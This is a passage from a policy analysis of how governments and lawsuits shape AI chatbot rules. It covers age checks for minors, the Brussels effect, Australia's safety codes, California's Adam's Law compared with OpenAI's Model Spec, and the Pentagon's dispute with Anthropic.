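Law probably explains much of this contrast, although the study does not establish it. Zhan and colleagues connect the Chinese apps' promises to label AI-generated content with rules China issued in 2023, but do not trace the age checks to a particular rule. China has required many online services to register users' real identities since 2017, so the apps may already have had much of the system needed for age checks, for reasons unrelated to children.

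The study covers what companies write, which may differ from what they do. Replika had introduced an age gate by 2023, though the Garante found it easy to evade. Grok had a Kids Mode by the time Common Sense Media tested it in the winter of 2025–26, but the testers found that Grok did not verify ages and could produce harmful material even with the mode on. xAI thus separated minors from adults slightly more than its terms suggest, but not enough to change the assessment.

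Even xAI has restricted adults when the pressure was specific enough. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of women and children, X announced that the Grok account on its platform would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers. This restriction is only partly a spillover from child protection, because many of the victims were adults. Age checks would not have solved the problem, because adult users could harm the people pictured as easily as teenagers could.

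The table compares the five companies' designs, with Maoxiang as the strictest of the Chinese apps.

| Company | Design | What an adult gives up | Evidence that law caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Excludes minors from open-ended chat | Privacy, or access to chat, if the system takes them for a minor | Strong for lawsuits and regulators' questions, but no statute required it |
| Anthropic | Excludes minors, with some cautious rules for everyone | Erotica, and possibly the account if Anthropic takes them for a minor | Weak, because the rule predates the chatbot laws |
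| Google | Separate versions | Erotica, and features across several services if Google misjudges their age | General regulatory pressure |
| Meta | Separate versions | Privacy, and AI characters if Meta misjudges their age | Strong for Instagram and Facebook after the 2026 settlement, less direct for the chatbots |
| xAI | Little separation | Very little, apart from some image editing | None for its age rules; public and regulatory pressure preceded the image limits |
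| Maoxiang | Separate versions, with real-name checks | Anonymity towards the company | Probable, given China's real-name rules |

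## How far one government's rule can shape a model everywhere

A company that sells the same product in many countries may follow the strictest country's rules in all of them, because one version costs less than several. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this pattern the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU has its main institutions. In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), she argued that the EU could spread its standards this way without treaties or other governments' cooperation.

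Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, distinguishes a de facto effect, where companies apply EU rules to customers elsewhere, from a de jure effect, where other governments write similar rules into their own laws. Local companies that already comply sometimes lobby for such laws. She gives five conditions for a government to have this kind of influence:

- a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it
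- regulators with the expertise and powers to enforce the rules
- the political will to set strict standards
- a target that cannot move away, such as consumers, whereas capital can go elsewhere
- a product that companies find impractical or too expensive to vary by market

The fifth condition explains why a company may follow one European rule worldwide and another only in Europe. Sometimes companies have no legal choice, since two global companies cannot merge everywhere except in the EU. Sometimes it is technically hard to treat Europeans differently, as when a company cannot easily separate their data from other people's. Offering two versions of a product may also be possible but too expensive. Some companies could afford two versions but still offer only one, because they don't want to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

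### What it costs to vary an AI system by country

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the theory to the EU's AI Act while it was still a draft. It concluded that the cost of a second version depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to diverge. A company may need to train and maintain two models if a rule requires different training data, but a second version is cheap if the rule requires only a change to the finished product. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

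Whether one country's rule changes a chatbot worldwide can depend on how much it costs the company to make a separate version for that country. In an invented example, applying the rule worldwide would cost the company $0.50 in lost revenue for each of its 100 million users outside that country, or $50 million. If a separate version requires a new model that costs $80 million, the company will give everyone the restricted version. If it requires only a different system prompt that costs $1 million, the company will confine the change to that country.

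Siegmann and Anderljung discussed a rule requiring chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI. A company could easily limit this notice to users with European internet addresses. They still saw a modest chance that such notices would spread, if people elsewhere came to think it dishonest to leave them out.

They also expected much of the Digital Services Act to have little effect on products abroad, because companies could vary their behaviour cheaply. TikTok's response fits that prediction, as it stopped most personalised advertising to minors in Europe and withdrew its Lite rewards programme only in the EU. They also thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter AI laws than the EU, but California and New York have since done so on chatbots and children, while the EU's rules on simulated relationships are still a proposal.

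More recent criticism concerns whether such influence is legitimate. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) cites a study that found strong signs of European privacy standards in other countries' laws, and objects that people in those countries had no democratic say in the standards. The study is evidence that governments copy laws, but it doesn't show that a company would change a chatbot's replies in Brazil to satisfy a regulator in Brussels.

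### The five conditions applied to chatbots

How readily a company will leave a market depends partly on how much of its business is there. OpenAI has too many users in the EU to leave easily. Luka blocked Replika's users in Italy within days because the country was a small enough part of its business.

Several governments are able to enforce their rules, as the orders from Italy's Garante and New York's penalties show, although the European Commission had not fined any company over the protection of minors by early November 2026. Strict rules are also no longer mainly European. New York, for example, bans chatbots from giving opinions to users whose age has not been checked.

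Chatbot users seem to meet the fourth condition, since they rarely emigrate to escape a rule. They can still avoid one by using a virtual private network to appear to be in another country, or by running a downloaded model on their own computer. Companies can also avoid a rule by blocking the country that made it, without moving any staff or equipment.

The fifth condition is the weakest for chatbots, because a company can vary one model's behaviour by putting a user's age group and location in the system prompt. OpenAI already has separate rules for teenagers and varies its age checks by country. Luka offered the Garante a special version of Replika for Italy.

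The exceptions are models whose weights a company releases and models it supplies to outside developers. In these cases, a protection that has to hold everywhere must be in the shared model. Siegmann and Anderljung made the related point that developers of general-purpose models may want products built on those models to meet EU requirements by default.

A company that already has separate versions of a product is more likely to keep using them when another rule arrives, according to Siegmann and Anderljung. Once OpenAI had built a teenage version of its chatbot, offering it in another country cost little, and the company had no need to change the adult version there. One government's rule could therefore influence how a chatbot treats 15-year-olds around the world, while affecting adults only through age checks and errors in those checks.

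### Australia's codes as a test

Australia's market is much smaller than the EU's, but it started regulating what AI companions may show minors before California's new law or New York's took effect. Its code for websites, apps and AI services came into force on 9 March 2026. According to eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025), the code applies only to material provided to users in Australia.

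The code covers AI services that can generate pornography or other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, high-impact violence or instructions for violence. The company assesses how likely Australian children are to generate each kind of material. A high risk puts the service in tier 1, which requires an age check. Services built mainly to produce such material are in tier 1 automatically.

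A chatbot is exempt from this category if its controls make the risk of anyone generating restricted material "immaterial". In effect, a company must either check ages or block the material for every Australian user. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that the check can happen at login or when someone asks for restricted material. With the later check, adults who don't ask for such material don't have to prove their age.

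*Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), a fact sheet from the regulator eSafety, says that companies may choose how to check users' ages and need not ask for government identification. The restricted categories don't include affectionate but non-sexual conversation, so the code would not stop an AI companion from telling a 14-year-old that it loved them.

The code places the duty on the service that people use. Supplying a trained model for other businesses to build into their products counts as a low-risk enterprise service. Sites that distribute models must require their customers to obey Australian law and act against those who don't, but they do not have to check the ages of people who use the models elsewhere. The code therefore gives developers little reason to change a shared model's weights.

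A week before the deadline, Reuters' *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026) reported on the 50 most popular text-based AI products. Reuters tested how the products responded to requests for restricted content, read their policies and asked the companies about their plans.

| Response to the code | Products |
|---|---|
| Age checks introduced or announced | 9 |
| Restricted content filtered for everyone, or a plan to block all Australians | 11 |
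| No visible steps | 30 |

Of the 20 products that had acted or planned to, 11 had chosen a course that also affected adults, slightly more than had chosen age checks. This is some of the best evidence of how AI companies respond to an either-or duty, but it has limits. The 11 include withdrawals as well as filters, and some of the filters probably predate the code. The count also gives a tiny companion app the same weight as ChatGPT. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots had no working or planned filter or age check, so many companies were ignoring the choice at that point.

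Changes at individual companies show more clearly where the effects occurred. In October 2025, eSafety used a separate power to question four companion services about how they protected children. The table shows what those four did next, along with other responses to Australian regulation.

| Service | Change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Age checks for Australian users, early 2026 | Australia, after an earlier start in the US |
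| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for minors | Beyond Australia, from November 2025 |
| Chub AI | Service withdrawn | Australia only |
| HammerAI | Plan to block users, at least initially | Australia only |
| Chai | Free chat restricted, with a subscription required | Not specified |
| Nomi | Promise of further age checks | Not specified |
| Pornhub and its sister sites | Only "safe for work" material on free services | Australia only |

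Australian pressure probably caused the withdrawals, since they affected no other country. It is a much weaker explanation for Character.AI's ban on minors. The company announced the ban 13 days after eSafety sent its questions, but it was also facing American lawsuits and questions from the FTC. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had ever used Character.AI. That is about 125,000 children, while the service had around 2 million users under 18 worldwide.

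Chai's change could affect adults directly, because those who used free chat now have to pay. eSafety counted the change among the improvements that followed its questions.

The regulator has since begun enforcing the code. eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026) ordered an unnamed AI service in May to introduce age checks for pornography. Ignoring such an order can lead to a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million). In June, Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued statement confirming three AI powered nudifying services withdrew* recorded that three services for making fake nude images had left Australia after enforcement. These changes were again local, and no AI company appears to have revised its model specification for all users because of the Australian code.

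Australian law may soon cover simulated relationships with chatbots as well as content. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reported that the lower house had amended a digital duty of care bill to make services protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence in place of human relationships. Parliament passed the legislation on 25 November 2026, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* explains that the first powers to take effect concern fake nude images and the removal of abusive material. It is therefore too early to know how companion services will respond to the rest.

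### Did Adam's Law shape OpenAI's rules or copy them?

Companies also influence the rules that governments adopt. The technology industry drafted Australia's codes, which the regulator, eSafety, accepted and now enforces. Biometric Update's *Australia expands age checks to AI chatbots, app stores, porn sites* quotes eSafety as saying that Aylo, Pornhub's owner, took part in the drafting before it chose to restrict its free sites instead of checking ages.

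Early in 2026, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure that would have created a comprehensive framework for regulating chatbots. They were unlikely partners, since Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064 in 2025. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit conversation.

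A coalition of child safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations criticised both the measure and the way its sponsors had proposed it, and wanted the legislature to write the law instead. OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the effort, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that SB 1119 (which became Adam's Law) and a parallel bill sought to build on the measure's framework. OpenAI therefore contributed to the proposal from which the law developed, though the legislature took over the drafting.

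The table compares three subjects in OpenAI's rules for teenagers and in the bill, in order of date.

| Subject | OpenAI, September to December 2025 | Bill as summarised, 25 June 2026 | OpenAI, 18 August 2026 | Adam's Law, signed 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | No flirting, and extra care with romantic role-play | No clause in the summary | No romantic language or role-play | No expressed or simulated romantic interest |
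| Claims of feeling | General rule for all users: no confident claim about consciousness either way | No claim to be sentient, conscious or human | No suggestion of consciousness, feelings or a body | No claim to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Emotional reliance | Encouragement of offline relationships and other sources of help | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child return often | No fostering of emotional dependence | No encouraging reliance for emotional support |

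OpenAI acted on both romance and emotional reliance before California passed Adam's Law. Altman ruled out flirting with teenagers nearly a year before Newsom signed it, and the state's earlier law, SB 243 of October 2025, restricted sexual material for known minors but not romance. OpenAI's October 2025 model update addressed emotional reliance for users of all ages, whereas Adam's Law is aimed at children.

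For claims of feeling, by contrast, the bill came before OpenAI's change. By June 2026 the bill barred chatbots from claiming to be sentient or conscious, and in August OpenAI tightened its rule for teenagers, possibly to prepare for the law. The August rule is broader than the statute because it covers hints of feelings or a body as well as outright claims.

The dates don't show who influenced whom. Legislators may have circulated the romance clause between late June and OpenAI's August announcement, and a committee's summary can leave out details of a bill. Legislators and OpenAI were also responding to the same events, especially Adam Raine's death and the lawsuit that followed. The similar wording could have come from those events, or from Common Sense Media, which worked with OpenAI and campaigned for legislation.

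OpenAI's account of how it updates its Model Spec is compatible with legal influence but doesn't prove it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) attributes most updates to public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in safety policy, and new capabilities and products. It gives the rules for under-18s as an example of adding coverage for new products and doesn't list new laws as a separate cause. But legal, policy and global affairs staff comment on drafts, and one of the document's three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", which gives the company reason to consider a likely law before it passes.

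Most plausibly, the influence ran both ways. OpenAI adopted some limits under threat of liability and helped propose a legal framework, legislators developed that framework, and OpenAI tightened its rules while the bill was pending. Bradford's account of the de jure effect describes similar lobbying by companies that already comply. OpenAI had already built age prediction and set rules for teenage users, so a law requiring similar work from its competitors would cost it relatively little.

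OpenAI can rewrite its Model Spec whenever it wants, but even where the law followed the spec, from July 2027 the company will risk penalties if it drops the corresponding protections for Californian children. Competitors that never adopted such rules will have to meet the same requirements, so the law can affect them more than it affects OpenAI.

### Three other ways to influence a model

Governments have also tried to influence AI companies by buying their products and by requiring them to publish information. These efforts are a useful comparison because they involve the same few companies.

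In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers of these models may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order relies on the government's purchasing power, and it states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

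Under the order, a vendor can disclose its model specification to show what judgments it has built into its model. But it is hard to find a rule that OpenAI adopted because of the order. OpenAI's Model Spec already included an instruction to take an objective point of view in February 2025, five months before the order. By March 2026, OpenAI described objectivity as a default that users can override with an explicit instruction, and promised never to use hidden instructions in its own products to compromise it. Those rules apply to all users. The order may have given OpenAI more reason to keep them, but the dates don't support the claim that OpenAI adopted them because of it.

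The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about removing limits on the government's use of Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026.

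The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

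Here the pressure on Anthropic came from the threat of losing government business. The dispute was over restrictions on what a customer may do with Claude. Anthropic could have given way in a contract with the military alone, without changing how Claude answers anyone else. The dispute does not appear to have led Anthropic to revise Claude's constitution.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure, whereas SB 243, signed the same year, restricts what a companion chatbot may produce (Governor of California, 2025). SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Each company decides what its framework contains, but the state can penalise it for failing to follow what it published.

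SB 53 mainly affects a company's safety framework rather than its model specification. OpenAI, for example, keeps its Preparedness Framework, which covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, separate from its Model Spec. A framework might lead a company to restrict help with biological weapons for all users, but the law doesn't specify what the model says about them.

| Approach | Lever | Change in a published specification | For whom |
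|---|---|---|---|
| Youth protection | Penalties and lawsuits | OpenAI's rules for under-18s, added in 2025 and tightened in 2026, with law as one of several causes | Minors, and adults taken for minors |
| Neutrality in federal purchasing | Government contracts | None clearly caused by the order, since OpenAI's objectivity rule is older | Federal customers directly |
| Pentagon dispute | Loss of government business | None apparent | Government users |
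| SB 53 | Disclosure | None required; companies publish separate safety frameworks | The public, as readers |

Youth protection has the clearest link to new text in a model specification, but the comparison includes only four cases. Companies may also change training or system prompts without publishing anything, and a government customer could have obtained different model behaviour through a private contract.

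### Why rules about children may be unusual

Child protection has support from both parties. Adam's Law passed California's legislature almost unanimously, and Newsom enacted 13 child safety bills at once, as MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported. Political neutrality is much more divisive, because people disagree about which answers are neutral. An AI company can therefore expect allies if it resists a neutrality rule, but few if it opposes protecting children from self-harm content.

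The victims are also easier to identify, as Adam Raine's case shows. A slanted answer about taxes may influence many people slightly, but it rarely leads to a plaintiff who can show a serious injury. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes that mostly haven't happened, so its supporters have had to argue from forecasts.

Injured children and their families can sue, which gives companies a reason to act before a legislature does, as OpenAI and Character.AI did. A company that loses a case over a teenager's death may have to pay damages and disclose internal documents in court, whereas the usual penalty for ignoring a procurement rule is a lost contract.

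Even so, support has limits. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, and the federal bills have stalled. Legislators who agree that children need protection can still disagree about age checks, lawsuits and whether federal law should override state law.

Companies can also comply by separating users by age, which leaves the service unchanged for most of their customers. They can separate a government department even more easily, because they know who signed the contract. But many of the adults whom a chatbot might harm can't be identified by age or contract. A company could identify adults who are lonely, suicidal or losing touch with reality only by monitoring what they say. That is why OpenAI's safeguards for emotional distress in late 2025 applied to adults in general, including many who didn't need them.
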